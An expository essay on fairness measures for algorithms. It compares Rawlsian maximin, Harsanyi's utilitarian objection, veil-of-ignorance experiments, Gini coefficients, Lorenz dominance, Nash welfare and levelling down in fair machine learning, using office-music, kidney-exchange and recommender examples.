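Many computer scientists call maximin "Rawlsian", after the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their class, talents or interests. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone. They would then allow social and economic inequalities only under fair equality of opportunity, and only if the inequalities benefited the least advantaged, a requirement Rawls called the difference principle.

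The difference principle is narrower than maximising minimum welfare. It applies to society's main political, economic and social institutions, which Rawls called the basic structure, and not to every decision made within them. It concerns primary goods rather than utility. These are things people need whatever their aims in life: rights, opportunities, positions of authority, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. The least advantaged are a group, roughly the income class with the poorest lifetime prospects, rather than the single worst-off person. Liberty and fair opportunity also take priority, so no gain to the poorest can justify restricting them.

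Rawls thought maximin was a reasonable rule for choosing under uncertainty only when three conditions hold: people cannot reliably estimate the probabilities, they care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could have intolerable outcomes. He argued that all three hold when people choose the principles of a whole society behind the veil of ignorance.

Choosing office music meets none of these conditions. A listener who doesn't know which of the five users they will be still knows that they have a one-in-five chance of being the worst-off. They would enjoy a rating above 5 and could live with a rating of 1. Someone waiting for a kidney does face an outcome that is hard to accept, but in a lottery they still know the odds.

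### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi had used much the same thought experiment in the 1950s, but concluded that people who did not know their position would choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, attacked Rawls's answer with examples. In one, a New Yorker has to choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of choosing the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin rules out that choice however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi wrote that, by the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street.

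His moral examples have the same structure. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets the drug. More generally, the smallest gain to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to others that still leaves them better off than that person. In the music example, maximin would replace Policy B with one that gives all five users 5.01. The worst-off user would gain 0.01, and the other four would lose 6.96 in total.

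Rawls considered this difficulty in his book and agreed that it would be strange if the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars depended on whether the worst-off gained or lost a penny. He argued that such choices do not arise in a society with equal liberties and open competition for positions, because there the prospects of the better-off and the worst-off tend to rise together over a wide range. In 1974 he replied to Harsanyi's examples, in a passage that Harsanyi quotes. He said that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle" and that he had never meant it to tell a doctor how to treat patients.

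Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". A government that divides a health budget makes the doctor's choice for hundreds of thousands of patients, and he saw no reason why moral principles should change with the number of people involved. He is right that size alone can't make the difference. But Rawls's better argument was that his principle is meant for the basic structure of society, and a health budget is only one decision within a society.

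That argument doesn't support applying maximin to an algorithm. An algorithm chooses among whatever options its problem offers, and when it sets a clinic's hours or picks an office playlist, nothing ensures that the worst-off user gains when everyone else does. The loss of total utility can range from trivial to enormous, depending on the problem. Rawls can't be cited in defence of maximin here, since he said it was not for cases like these.

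Harsanyi did think the principle was useful in practice. In studies of taxation, for example, he considered it a convenient approximation because it requires few detailed comparisons between people. To apply maximin, we need to know who is worst off under each policy and which of those people is doing better, but not whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. Comparing policies by the sum of utilities requires us to know that too. Minimum welfare needs less information, but it depends on one user's utility, so it is sensitive to errors in measuring that utility.

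### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed partly about what people would choose, and experimenters have tested this. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, approximated Rawls's original position in the laboratory. Groups had to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income before their members knew which share they would get. The groups reached agreement, as Rawls had predicted, but not on his principle. By far the most popular choice was to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

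Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, argue that philosophers had failed to settle the question because each reasoned alone, from a single point of view, about a result that depends on give and take within a group. They also report a replication in Poland. Rawls and Harsanyi had both predicted what rational people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and the groups chose something neither had predicted. The experiment is evidence against those predictions, but it is poor evidence about what is just, since people can agree on something unfair.

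Later work supports this. National Affairs' *All's Fair* summarises an experiment by the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch in which people chose more equal distributions behind the veil of ignorance than when they knew their own position, but only a minority followed maximin. Many participants wanted equality for its own sake as well as insurance against ending up at the bottom.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the question to an AI system that helps several people at once. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies. Each participant harvested trees for a cash bonus in a group of four, though the other three members were really computer programs. The group's four fields had different numbers of trees, and an AI assistant could add to the harvest.

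The participant chose the assistant's principle. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which sent it to the richer fields, or collect trees for the players who started with the greatest disadvantage. Some participants chose behind the veil, before they knew which field they had, and the rest chose afterwards.

| Study | Participants | What was new | Odds ratio for helping the disadvantaged, behind the veil against not |
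|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the harvest | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | A game that participants played | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" in place of descriptions | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, because the range of uncertainty in study 1 ran from 2.7 to 37.6. The effect was unclear in study 5, where participants saw charts of the results but no description of the principles in words.

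After the harvest, participants got a new random position and chose again, knowing what it was. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and now stood to lose by it, 66% kept their choice if they had first chosen behind the veil, compared with 30% if they had not. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to lose by it, the veil made little difference: 29% kept their choice if they had first chosen behind it, compared with 33% if they had not.

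Weidinger and colleagues attribute the effect more to concern for fairness than to fear of risk. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choices accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. This comparison probably overstates the role of fairness, because participants explained their choices after making them and some may have been justifying decisions they had made for other reasons.

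The studies don't show that people want maximin. Participants could choose only between two principles, and neither was to maximize the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, which Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing next. In the playable version, the assistant helped mainly the two poorer fields, not just the poorest. A participant who would have preferred a guaranteed minimum had good reason to pick the principle that helped the disadvantaged, so the result is compatible with what Frohlich and colleagues found.

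A designer can set a floor that every user's welfare must reach and choose the policy with the highest total among those that meet it, instead of maximising minimum welfare. With a floor of 4, Policy A is excluded, and B beats C because its total is higher. With a floor of 1, Policy A wins. Because only the total matters above the floor, the vector 5, 5, 5, 5, 20 would beat Policy B with a floor of 5, although leximin ranks B higher. The designer has to decide how much welfare is enough for every user, which maximising the minimum doesn't require.

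## When do the two measures rank the same policies differently?

Among the music policies, C has the lowest Gini coefficient and B has the highest minimum welfare. Those two policies differ in total welfare, but the measures can also rank policies with the same total differently, because they depend on different parts of the Lorenz curve.

### The start of the curve and the area under it

The ratio *r* of the minimum utility to the mean is 0.14 for Policy A, 0.78 for B and 1 for C. The first segment of the Lorenz curve represents the worst-off user, who makes up 1/*n* of the users and has *r*/*n* of the total utility, so *r* is the slope of the curve at its start. The Gini coefficient depends instead on the area under the whole curve.

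The value of *r* limits the Gini coefficient because users are sorted by utility, so the Lorenz curve never gets flatter from left to right. For a given *r*, the curve is highest when everyone except the worst-off user has the same utility, and lowest when everyone has the minimum except one user, who has all the rest.

Both extremes can be calculated from the gaps in utility between pairs of users. The Gini coefficient is the sum of those gaps divided by *n*² times the mean. The gaps involving the worst-off user add up to the total utility minus *n* times the minimum, which is *n* × mean × (1 − *r*). The other gaps can't be negative, so the Gini is at least (1 − *r*)/*n*.

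For the upper limit, subtract the minimum from everyone's utility. This leaves every gap unchanged, and the utilities now add up to *n* × mean × (1 − *r*). The largest multiplier that any user's utility can have in the sum of the gaps is *n* − 1, so the sum is at most *n* − 1 times that total. Writing *G* for the Gini coefficient, we get:

(1 − *r*)/*n* ≤ *G* ≤ (1 − *r*)(*n* − 1)/*n*

For Policy A the limits are 0.171 and 0.686, and the actual value is 0.229. For Policy B they are 0.044 and 0.175, and the actual value is 0.0625.

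With two users the limits coincide, and *G* is always (1 − *r*)/2. The Gini and the minimum therefore rank policies for two users the same way if the total is fixed. If the total varies, they can disagree. For example, utilities of 2 and 4 have a higher minimum than 1 and 1, but a worse Gini.

The more users a service has, the wider the range of utilities the worst-off user can have at a given Gini coefficient. If one user in a million gets nothing and the rest get equal amounts, the Gini is 0.000001, which rounds to 0.000 at three decimal places. A Gini coefficient guarantees that the worst-off user gets something only if it is below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of users, and this almost never happens in a large service.

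The Gini coefficient limits how well off the worst-off user can be. If the Gini is 0.3, that user has less than 70% of the mean utility. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, use this limit to study whether an aid programme should target whole areas or individuals. They score each area by the share of its residents who are already well off. If the Gini across areas is 0.3, the share in the worst-off area is more than 30% below the average. A high Gini therefore means that sending aid to the worst-off area does much better than choosing an area at random.

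### Four users and a fixed total

In each of these vectors, four users have a total utility of 12.

| Utility vector | Minimum welfare | Gini coefficient | Nash welfare (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 4, 4 | 1 | 0.208 | 48 |
| 2, 2, 2, 6 | 2 | 0.25 | 48 |
| 2, 3, 3, 4 | 2 | 0.125 | 72 |

The Gini coefficient is the same for utilities of 0, 4, 4, 4 as for 2, 2, 2, 6, because the pairwise gaps are identical. It does not distinguish one user falling 4 units behind three equal users from one user getting 4 units ahead of them. The minimum utility does, since it is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second.

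Consider two policies for four users, one giving utilities of 2, 2, 2 and 6 and the other 2, 3, 3 and 4. They tie on the utility of the worst-off user, which is 2 under both. But the Gini coefficient is twice as high for the first policy, where one user gets half of the total utility.

The two measures rank the utilities 1, 3, 4, 4 and 2, 2, 2, 6 in opposite orders. Moving from the first set to the second doubles the worst-off user's utility but widens the gap between the best-off user and everyone else. Nash welfare is the same for both. Someone choosing between them has to decide whether the worst-off user's gain matters more than the wider gap.

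Such disagreements occur in tests of real systems. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) had four small open language models from 2024 recommend films, jobs and musicians. They ran each model with and without personal details in the prompt, for eight runs per dataset. For films, they divided users into 12 groups by gender, age and whether the person worked. They scored how well the recommendations matched what users later liked, on a scale from 0 to 1. They reported the average score of the worst-off quarter of the groups instead of the single lowest score.

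When the prompt for one model, Ministral-8B, included the personal details, the average for the worst-off groups rose from 0.059 to 0.107. The Gini coefficient across the groups worsened from 0.248 to 0.275, because the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups grew from 0.290 to 0.500. A designer who cares about the worst-off groups would include the details, and one who relies on the Gini coefficient would leave them out. Neither designer should be too confident, since the smallest group had only two people. The same two of the eight runs were fairest by both measures.

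In the job recommendations, the average for the worst-off quarter was 0.000 in all eight runs, so it could not rank them, while the Gini coefficient ranged from 0.740 to 0.939. Minimums often have this problem when many users get nothing useful. Rampisela and colleagues point out that the minimum over individual users would be zero for most models.

### Seven pairs waiting for kidneys

In the kidney example with four pairs, the Gini coefficient and leximin select the same lottery, which chooses each swap half the time. Chang and colleagues give a second example, in which the Gini coefficient ranks the utilitarian algorithm higher.

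A kidney exchange programme has seven patient–donor pairs. Two of them, the connectors, can either take part in a three-way swap with pair 1 or each join a separate three-way swap with two of the other four pairs. The programme can therefore arrange three transplants or six. If it chooses the single swap with probability *t*, pair 1 has a chance of *t*, the connectors are certain of a transplant, and the other four pairs each have a chance of 1 − *t*.

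| *t* | Pair 1 | Each connector | Each of the other four | Expected transplants | Gini coefficient | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.143 | Sum, Gini |
| 1/5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.148 | Nash welfare |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.159 | Maximin, leximin |

The Gini coefficient is lowest when pair 1 has no chance. One user then has nothing and the other six are equal, so the Gini is 1/7, the lowest it can be when one of seven users has nothing.

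Giving pair 1 a chance reduces the sum of the gaps. At *t* = 0, pair 1 is a full unit behind each of the other six, so the gaps add up to 6. As *t* rises, pair 1 catches up, but the other four pairs fall behind the two connectors, which creates eight new gaps. Between *t* = 0 and *t* = 1/2, the sum of the gaps is 6 − 2*t*, which drops by only 17%, while the expected number of transplants, 6 − 3*t*, drops by 25%. The Gini coefficient is proportional to the sum of the gaps divided by the expected number of transplants, so it rises.

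In the four-pair example, giving pair 1 an even chance instead of none halves the sum of the gaps and lowers the total by only 17%, so the Gini improves. Whether helping the worst-off user improves the Gini therefore depends on how much it lowers total utility. The minimum does not reflect that loss. In the seven-pair case, a programme that adopted the Gini to be fair to pair 1 would follow the same policy as one that only counts transplants.

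Chang and colleagues say that the Gini depends on how many patients have no chance, whereas Nash welfare is zero if even one patient has none. Even so, maximizing Nash welfare gives pair 1 only a one-in-five chance here. Nash welfare is the product *t*(1 − *t*)⁴, and when *t* rises above one-fifth, the losses to the other four pairs outweigh pair 1's gain.

### A test that every welfare function accepts

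We can ask whether one policy is better than another under every reasonable welfare function, instead of comparing single numbers. When two policies have the same mean, Atkinson's theorem lets us check this by comparing their ordinary Lorenz curves. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) recall that this was surprising because economists had mostly seen the Lorenz curve as a way to describe inequality without judging welfare.

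In 1983 the economist Anthony Shorrocks extended the method to policies with different totals. His generalised Lorenz curve plots running totals of utility divided by the number of users, instead of shares of the total, so it ends at the mean and its first step is the minimum divided by the number of users. If one policy's curve is never below another's and is above it somewhere, the policy is at least as good under every welfare function that never falls when someone gains or when a better-off user transfers utility to a worse-off one. The sum, the minimum and Nash welfare are all such functions.

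For the music policies, the running totals from the worst-off user up are:

| Policy | 1 user | 2 users | 3 users | 4 users | 5 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 16 | 25 | 35 |
| B | 5 | 11 | 18 | 25 | 32 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |

B is higher than C in every column, so the test ranks B above C, whereas the Gini coefficient ranks C above B. B is higher than A in the first three columns but lower in the last, so the test does not rank A and B. Choosing between them means deciding whether a higher total is worth leaving the worse-off with less.

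Minimum welfare never contradicts the generalised Lorenz test. If one policy's running totals are all at least as high as another's, then its first running total, which is the minimum, is too. The Gini coefficient can contradict the test, but only when the policies differ in total welfare. When total welfare is the same, the generalised and ordinary Lorenz curves rank the policies the same way, and the Gini coefficient must be consistent with that ranking.

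In the seven-pair kidney example, the two worst-off pairs have a combined chance of 1 when *t* is between 0 and 1/2. Increasing *t* within that range raises the worst-off pair's chance but lowers every running total after the second, so the curves cross and the test does not rank any of these lotteries above another. The test does rule out every *t* above 1/2, because the four pairs then have the lowest chances and all the running totals fall.

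Bellù and Liberati (2005), in *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, explain how to rank distributions when the curves cross once. Shorrocks's theorem does not apply then, so the ranking requires further assumptions about the welfare function and the shape of the distributions. People who rank such policies by a single number also make assumptions like these, often without stating them.

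Alternatively, a person can choose among all the policies that the Lorenz test does not reject. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke et al., 2024) takes this approach with algorithms that plan transport networks in Xi'an and Amsterdam, where a new line helps some groups of residents more than others. A system trained in the usual way looks for every policy that has no Pareto improvement, and the number of these can grow exponentially with the number of groups. Far fewer policies usually pass the Lorenz test, so the system has fewer to learn and the planner has fewer to compare.

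The planner can also loosen the test with a number λ between 0 and 1. At 0 the system compares running totals of the sorted utilities, at 1 it compares the sorted utilities themselves, position by position, and in between it uses a weighted average of the two. For example, moving 3 units turns utilities of 8 and 0 into 5 and 3, which the Lorenz test ranks higher. With any λ above 0 it no longer does, because the best-off user's own utility now counts separately and has fallen. The transfer principle therefore holds only when λ is exactly 0.

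### When every measure picks the same policy

Sometimes one available policy has the highest running total at every point. Everyone who accepts the transfer principle can then agree on that policy, and the choice between measures doesn't matter. Chang and colleagues give a condition under which this happens for kidney lotteries.

The condition has two parts. First, every exchange plan that the lottery can choose must serve the maximum possible number of pairs. Second, the largest number of pairs that a single plan could serve from a given set must be submodular, meaning that adding a pair to the set raises this number by no more than adding the same pair to any smaller set within it.

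Under these conditions, every lottery has the same sum, and the leximin lottery has running totals at least as high as any other lottery's. It therefore also has the lowest Gini coefficient and the highest Nash welfare. Programmes that use only two-way swaps and always carry out as many as possible meet these conditions. Chang and colleagues show that the agreement also holds when a programme fixes the number of two-way swaps and gives some of them more weight, for example because a patient's case is urgent. With three-way swaps, the plans can differ in size, as in both kidney examples.

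The two measures can rank policies differently even when every policy gives the same total utility. Suppose an algorithm can give four users utilities of 1, 3, 4, 4 or 2, 2, 2, 6, or choose between these options by lottery. The total is always 12. If the algorithm picks the second option with probability *x*, the lowest expected utility is 1 + *x* and the Gini coefficient of the expected utilities is (10 + 2*x*)/48. Both increase with *x*, so the minimum is best at *x* = 1 and the Gini coefficient is best at *x* = 0.

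### What properties each measure has

*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2018) shows which of these properties the main welfare functions have. The notes leave out inequality indices, but the entries for the Gini coefficient follow from its definition. Each of the five measures ignores which user has which utility, and its ranking of policies stays the same if we multiply everyone's utility by the same positive number. The entries for Nash welfare assume that every utility is above zero.

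| Property | Sum | Gini | Minimum | Leximin | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Pareto improvement always counts as better | Yes | No | No, can tie | Yes | Yes |
| A transfer to a worse-off user always counts as fairer | No, always ties | Yes | No, often ties | Yes | Yes |
| We can ignore users who are unaffected by the choice | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding the same amount to everyone keeps the ranking | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
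| Multiplying one user's utilities keeps the ranking | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| It needs only comparisons of who is better off | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The third row matters when a company changes an algorithm in a way that affects only some of its users. With the sum, leximin or Nash welfare, the company can judge the change by looking at those users alone. With the minimum, it may also need to know the utilities of the unaffected users. In an example from the notes, the vectors 1, 7, 8 and 1, 3, 5 have the same minimum, but if the first user has 11 instead of 1 in both, the minimums are 7 and 3.

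The Gini has the same problem. In the earlier example, an update changed three users' utilities and improved the Gini for all five, and the two unaffected users had 8 each. If they had 100 each, the update would make the Gini slightly worse. To find out whether the update had made the algorithm fairer, the company would have to measure even the users it didn't affect.

The notes also explain what separates the sum from Nash welfare. Both are anonymous, both let us ignore unaffected users, and neither counts an equalising transfer as a change for the worse. If we also require the ranking to stay the same when we add a constant to each user's utilities, where the constant can differ between users, then under mild technical assumptions only the sum remains. If we instead require it to stay the same when we multiply each user's utilities by their own positive constant, only Nash welfare remains.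 The choice between them depends on what we know about the utilities. If we don't know where each user's zero is, we can only compare gains and losses, and if we don't know each user's unit, we can only compare proportions.

### Mandal and Gan's case for Nash welfare

Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to choose an objective for algorithms that make a sequence of decisions affecting several people. They proposed four axioms:

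- Every Pareto improvement counts as better.
- The measure is anonymous.
- The measure is continuous, so that if one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.
- The ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each user's utilities under them.

They proved that only Nash welfare, and measures that rank policies identically to it, satisfy all four axioms. Minimum welfare fails the axiom about Pareto improvements and the one about ratios. Generalised Gini welfare, the weighted sum that gives worse-off users larger weights, fails only the one about ratios. They did not include the Gini coefficient in their comparison, but it fails the same two axioms as minimum welfare.

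Their counterexample for ratios has two users. In a version with simpler numbers, one policy gives them utilities of 4 and 4, and another gives them 6 and 3, so the first has the higher minimum. If we measure the second user's utility in units a quarter of the size, the policies give 4 and 16, and 6 and 12, so the second has the higher minimum. The ranking by generalised Gini welfare also reverses, using weights of 3/4 and 1/4, which correspond to the Gini coefficient. Nash welfare is higher for the second policy both times, by 18 to 16 and then by 72 to 64.

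The ratio axiom suits choosing office music, where users rate on private scales, but Chen and Hooker's doubt about it is hard to answer for allocating kidneys. A patient whose chance of a transplant is four times as high is better off, so the ranking of policies should be able to change.

Other axioms support other measures. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only that a measure count Pareto improvements as better, treat users impartially and satisfy the transfer principle. Generalised Gini welfare meets all three requirements if its weights are positive and decreasing. *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism* (2026) derives a generalised form of the Gini from axioms about how to rank Lorenz curves. The paper acknowledges that one of these axioms already contains the egalitarian judgement. In Mandal and Gan's theorem, that judgement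 likewise comes mostly from one axiom, the ratio axiom.

Their paper also contains a guarantee that doesn't depend on accepting the axioms. The policy with the highest Nash welfare gives every user at least 1/*n* of what they would get under the policy with the highest minimum, as long as that minimum is above zero. The proof also shows that if we switch from the Nash policy to any other and add up each user's percentage gain or loss, the sum is never positive. In the seven-pair kidney example, when we switch from *t* = 1/5 to *t* = 0, pair 1 loses its entire chance, a loss of 100%, and four other pairs' chances rise by 25% each, so the sum is zero.

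The proof that no measure except Nash welfare satisfies the axioms covers only utilities above zero, but the rewards in the paper can be zero, and then Nash welfare breaks the first axiom. Utilities of 0, 5 and 5 are a Pareto improvement on 0, 1 and 1, yet both products are 0. Ahmed and Ghasemi, who adopted Nash welfare in 2026 partly because of its axioms, use the same property to build hard problems for their algorithms, in which some users' favourite options are worth nothing to anybody else. If one user gets nothing under every available policy, Nash welfare is 0 for all the policies and can't rank them. Minimum welfare has the same problem, but leximin and the sum can still rank the policies by the other users' utilities.

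## Why can a lower Gini coefficient leave everyone worse off, and what repairs it?

Policy C has a perfect Gini coefficient of 0, yet all five music listeners would prefer Policy B. An algorithm that minimised the coefficient would still choose C, and music that everyone rated at 1 would also have a coefficient of 0.

### Dividing by the total

The Gini coefficient divides the gaps between users by their total utility, so it depends only on each user's share of the total. Shares always add up to 100%, so when one user gains, everyone else's share shrinks, even if their utilities stay the same.

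Suppose that, under Policy A, the user with a utility of 9 starts to like the music a little more and rises to 9.5. Nobody loses, but the worst-off user's share drops from 2.86% to 2.82%, and the Gini coefficient rises from 0.229 to 0.231. If the user with 10 falls to 9 instead, nobody gains, yet the coefficient improves to 0.212.

Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, trace the problem to this division, because of which minimising the Gini coefficient does not in general give a Pareto-optimal result, one where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The problem disappears when the total is fixed. For example, a music service has a fixed amount of listeners' attention to spread over its artists, so one artist can lose exposure only if another gains it.

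Leaving out the division would still rank C first, because the average gap between users is 0 under C and 0.8 under B. A better measure has to count how much utility there is as well as how evenly users share it.

### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers have met the same problem in the idea of equality itself. Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) examines the belief that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. If that is true, removing an inequality must be an improvement in at least one way, however it happens. It would be in one way better if a natural disaster destroyed the extra wealth of the better-off and helped nobody, or if everyone who can see were blinded, even though this would do nothing for people who are already blind. Many people find these conclusions absurd, and Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection.

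The usual reply is that equality is only one value among several. Parfit called people who take this view pluralist egalitarians. They think an outcome is better if it is more equal and also better if people have more, so they can say that C is better than B in one respect but worse overall. Parfit quotes the philosopher Larry Temkin, who says that "Equality is not all that matters." Temkin accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but he would still not blind anybody.

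Parfit did not think this reply was enough. The objection is that levelling down does not make an outcome better in any way, but a pluralist still has to say that it does in one way. Parfit (2012) repeated the point, writing that we should reject a moral theory that makes implausible claims about which facts can make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are sensible.

He also thought the objection was not decisive. Much of its appeal comes from the idea that nothing can be better unless it is better for someone. But many people believe it would be better if a mass murderer who escaped justice had suffered for his crimes, even if the suffering benefited no one. Anyone who believes that can't dismiss equality just because a more equal outcome benefits no one.

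Parfit's alternative was the Priority View, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compared badly off people to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. In the same way, a badly off person's claim to help depends on how badly off they are, whether or not anyone else has more. On this view, levelling down is not an improvement in any way. Nash welfare has this structure, since maximising the product of users' utilities is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, and each logarithm depends on only one user's utility.

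The philosopher Harry Frankfurt rejected the value of equality more directly. He argued that what matters is whether each person has enough, and that once everyone does, it is not a moral problem if some have more. If a rating of 4 is enough, everyone has enough under both B and C, so B's small inequality is no reason to prefer C. If enough means 5, all five users fall short under C but none do under B.

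These disagreements matter less than they may seem to when measuring algorithms, because all of the views above allow us to prefer B to C. Choosing C requires valuing only equality, and Parfit thought equality could not plausibly be anyone's only value. Yet designing an algorithm only to minimise the Gini coefficient treats it as the only value.

### Levelling down in machine learning

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that much of the field has adopted this view by accident. They write about gaps between groups, such as men and women, but the mechanism is the same.

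Their main example is a system that predicts who will develop lung cancer. It has lower recall for Black patients than for white ones, which means it finds a smaller share of the people who will get the disease. Its developers can relabel as high-risk the Black patients it was least sure were low-risk. The system then catches more cancers, but some patients get unnecessary scans. If a gap in recall remains when further relabelling would cause too many false alarms, the developers can close it only by relabelling some white patients as low-risk. This makes recall equal, but the system misses more cancers in white patients and no Black patient benefits.

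Developers rarely choose that last step deliberately. Fairness methods usually search for the most accurate system that treats the groups equally by some measure. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions. These methods therefore lose the least accuracy when they close a gap by raising one group's recall and lowering the other's.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In each test, the gap closed partly because the better-served group did worse. But the worse-served group also gained, and Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the tests don't show whether the losses were necessary. A 2022 computer vision study by Dominik Zietlow and others, which they cite, provides clearer evidence. Most of the fairness methods it examined made recall more equal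 by lowering the average recall of every group.

Readers often can't tell that this has happened, because fairness reports tend to give the gap between groups without each group's own rate. Reporting a Gini coefficient without the mean also leaves out how well off users are.

Levelling down is sometimes defensible. Benton County in Oregon responded to a lawsuit against same-sex marriage by suspending all marriage licences until the courts had ruled, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. The suspension was temporary and meant to extend marriage to everyone. By contrast, when a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Mittelstadt and colleagues think that levelling down can be justified when it removes an entrenched advantage that keeps others out, but that it rarely is in machine learning. For example, missing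 a white patient's cancer does not free up anything for a Black patient.

One proposal is for developers to set a minimum rate that the system must reach for every group, instead of requiring equal rates. This applies the idea of a welfare floor to groups. It gives developers no reason to make the system worse for anyone already above the minimum.

### Multiplying by the mean

A simpler repair is to multiply the mean utility by (1 − *G*), where *G* is the Gini coefficient. The result is the mean utility with a deduction for inequality.

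We can see why this works by writing it as a weighted sum. Put the *n* users in order, with *i* = 1 for the worst-off. The gaps between pairs of users add up to the sum of each utility multiplied by 2*i* − *n* − 1, and *G* is that sum divided by *n*² times the mean. Multiplying *G* by the mean cancels the division by total utility, which leaves:

mean × (1 − *G*) = mean − (sum of the gaps)/*n*²

A user's utility counts 1/*n* towards the mean, which is the same as *n*/*n*². Subtracting the multiplier for the gaps gives the user in position *i* a weight of:

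(*n* − (2*i* − *n* − 1))/*n*² = (2(*n* − *i*) + 1)/*n*²

For five users the weights are 9/25, 7/25, 5/25, 3/25 and 1/25. Policy B scores 6.0, Policy A 5.4 and Policy C 4.0, so Policy B, which is best for the worst-off user, now ranks first and Policy C ranks last.

Every weight is positive, so the score rises whenever anyone gains and nobody loses, and levelling down always lowers it. When A's top user falls from 10 to 9, the score drops by 0.7%, from 5.40 to 5.36, while the mean drops by 2.9%. The Gini coefficient improves only because it depends on the score divided by the mean, and that ratio rises when the mean falls by a larger percentage than the score.

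Parfit's examples show that this formula describes a pluralist egalitarian. He compared three states of the world: everyone at 150; half the people at 199 and half at 200; and half at 101 and half at 200. He expected most pluralists to rank the second state first and the third last. The formula gives the same ranking, with scores of 150, 199.25 and 125.75 respectively.

Parfit then asked how low the worse-off half could fall, with the other half at 200, before it would be better for everyone to have 150. He thought the question might be hard to answer anywhere between about 120 and 150, and that pluralists had no principled way to settle it. The formula gives a threshold of 133⅓, but that exact figure depends on the Gini weights, and Parfit's argument doesn't establish that those weights are right.

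Multiplying by the mean does not always help the worst-off user either. In the kidney exchange with seven pairs, the Gini coefficient was lowest when pair 1 had no chance. If pair 1's chance is *t*, between 0 and 1/2, mean × (1 − *G*) is (36 − 19*t*)/49, which is also highest when *t* is 0. The worst-off pair, pair 1, has a weight of 13/49 in this score, but the four pairs that lose as *t* rises have a combined weight of 32/49.

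In a large service, the weights are close to 2/*n* for the worst-off user, 1/*n* for the median user and zero for the best-off user. A unit of utility for the worst-off user therefore counts only about twice as much as a unit for the median user.

We can change the size of the deduction by using mean × (1 − λ*G*), where λ is a number we choose. At λ = 0, only the mean counts. Policy A scores 7 − 1.6λ and Policy B scores 6.4 − 0.4λ, so Policy A scores higher when λ is below 1/2 and Policy B scores higher when it is above.

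Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, complain that numbers like λ mean little to the people who must choose them. They discuss a 2019 proposal by Eisenhandler and Tzur to maximise total utility times (1 − *G*). Optimisation software handles this formula easily, but Chen and Hooker point out that it fixes the balance between total utility and equality without justifying that balance. They prefer a rule whose parameter is an amount of utility. Users within that amount of the worst-off user get priority, and a manager can at least discuss whether the amount is reasonable.

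### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (2020) used equality times productivity as the goal of an AI system that sets taxes in a simulated economy. The economy's workers are also AI agents, trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Some benchmarks for language models use composite scores similar to equality times productivity.

Productivity is the agents' total income, and equality is one minus a Gini coefficient. The ordinary Gini coefficient can't exceed (*n* − 1)/*n*, so some researchers multiply it by *n*/(*n* − 1) to make its maximum 1. *The AI Economist* appears to do this. This scaling is equivalent to setting λ to *n*/(*n* − 1) in the formula above. It gives the user in position *i* a weight of 2(*n* − *i*)/(*n*(*n* − 1)), so the best-off user's weight is zero.

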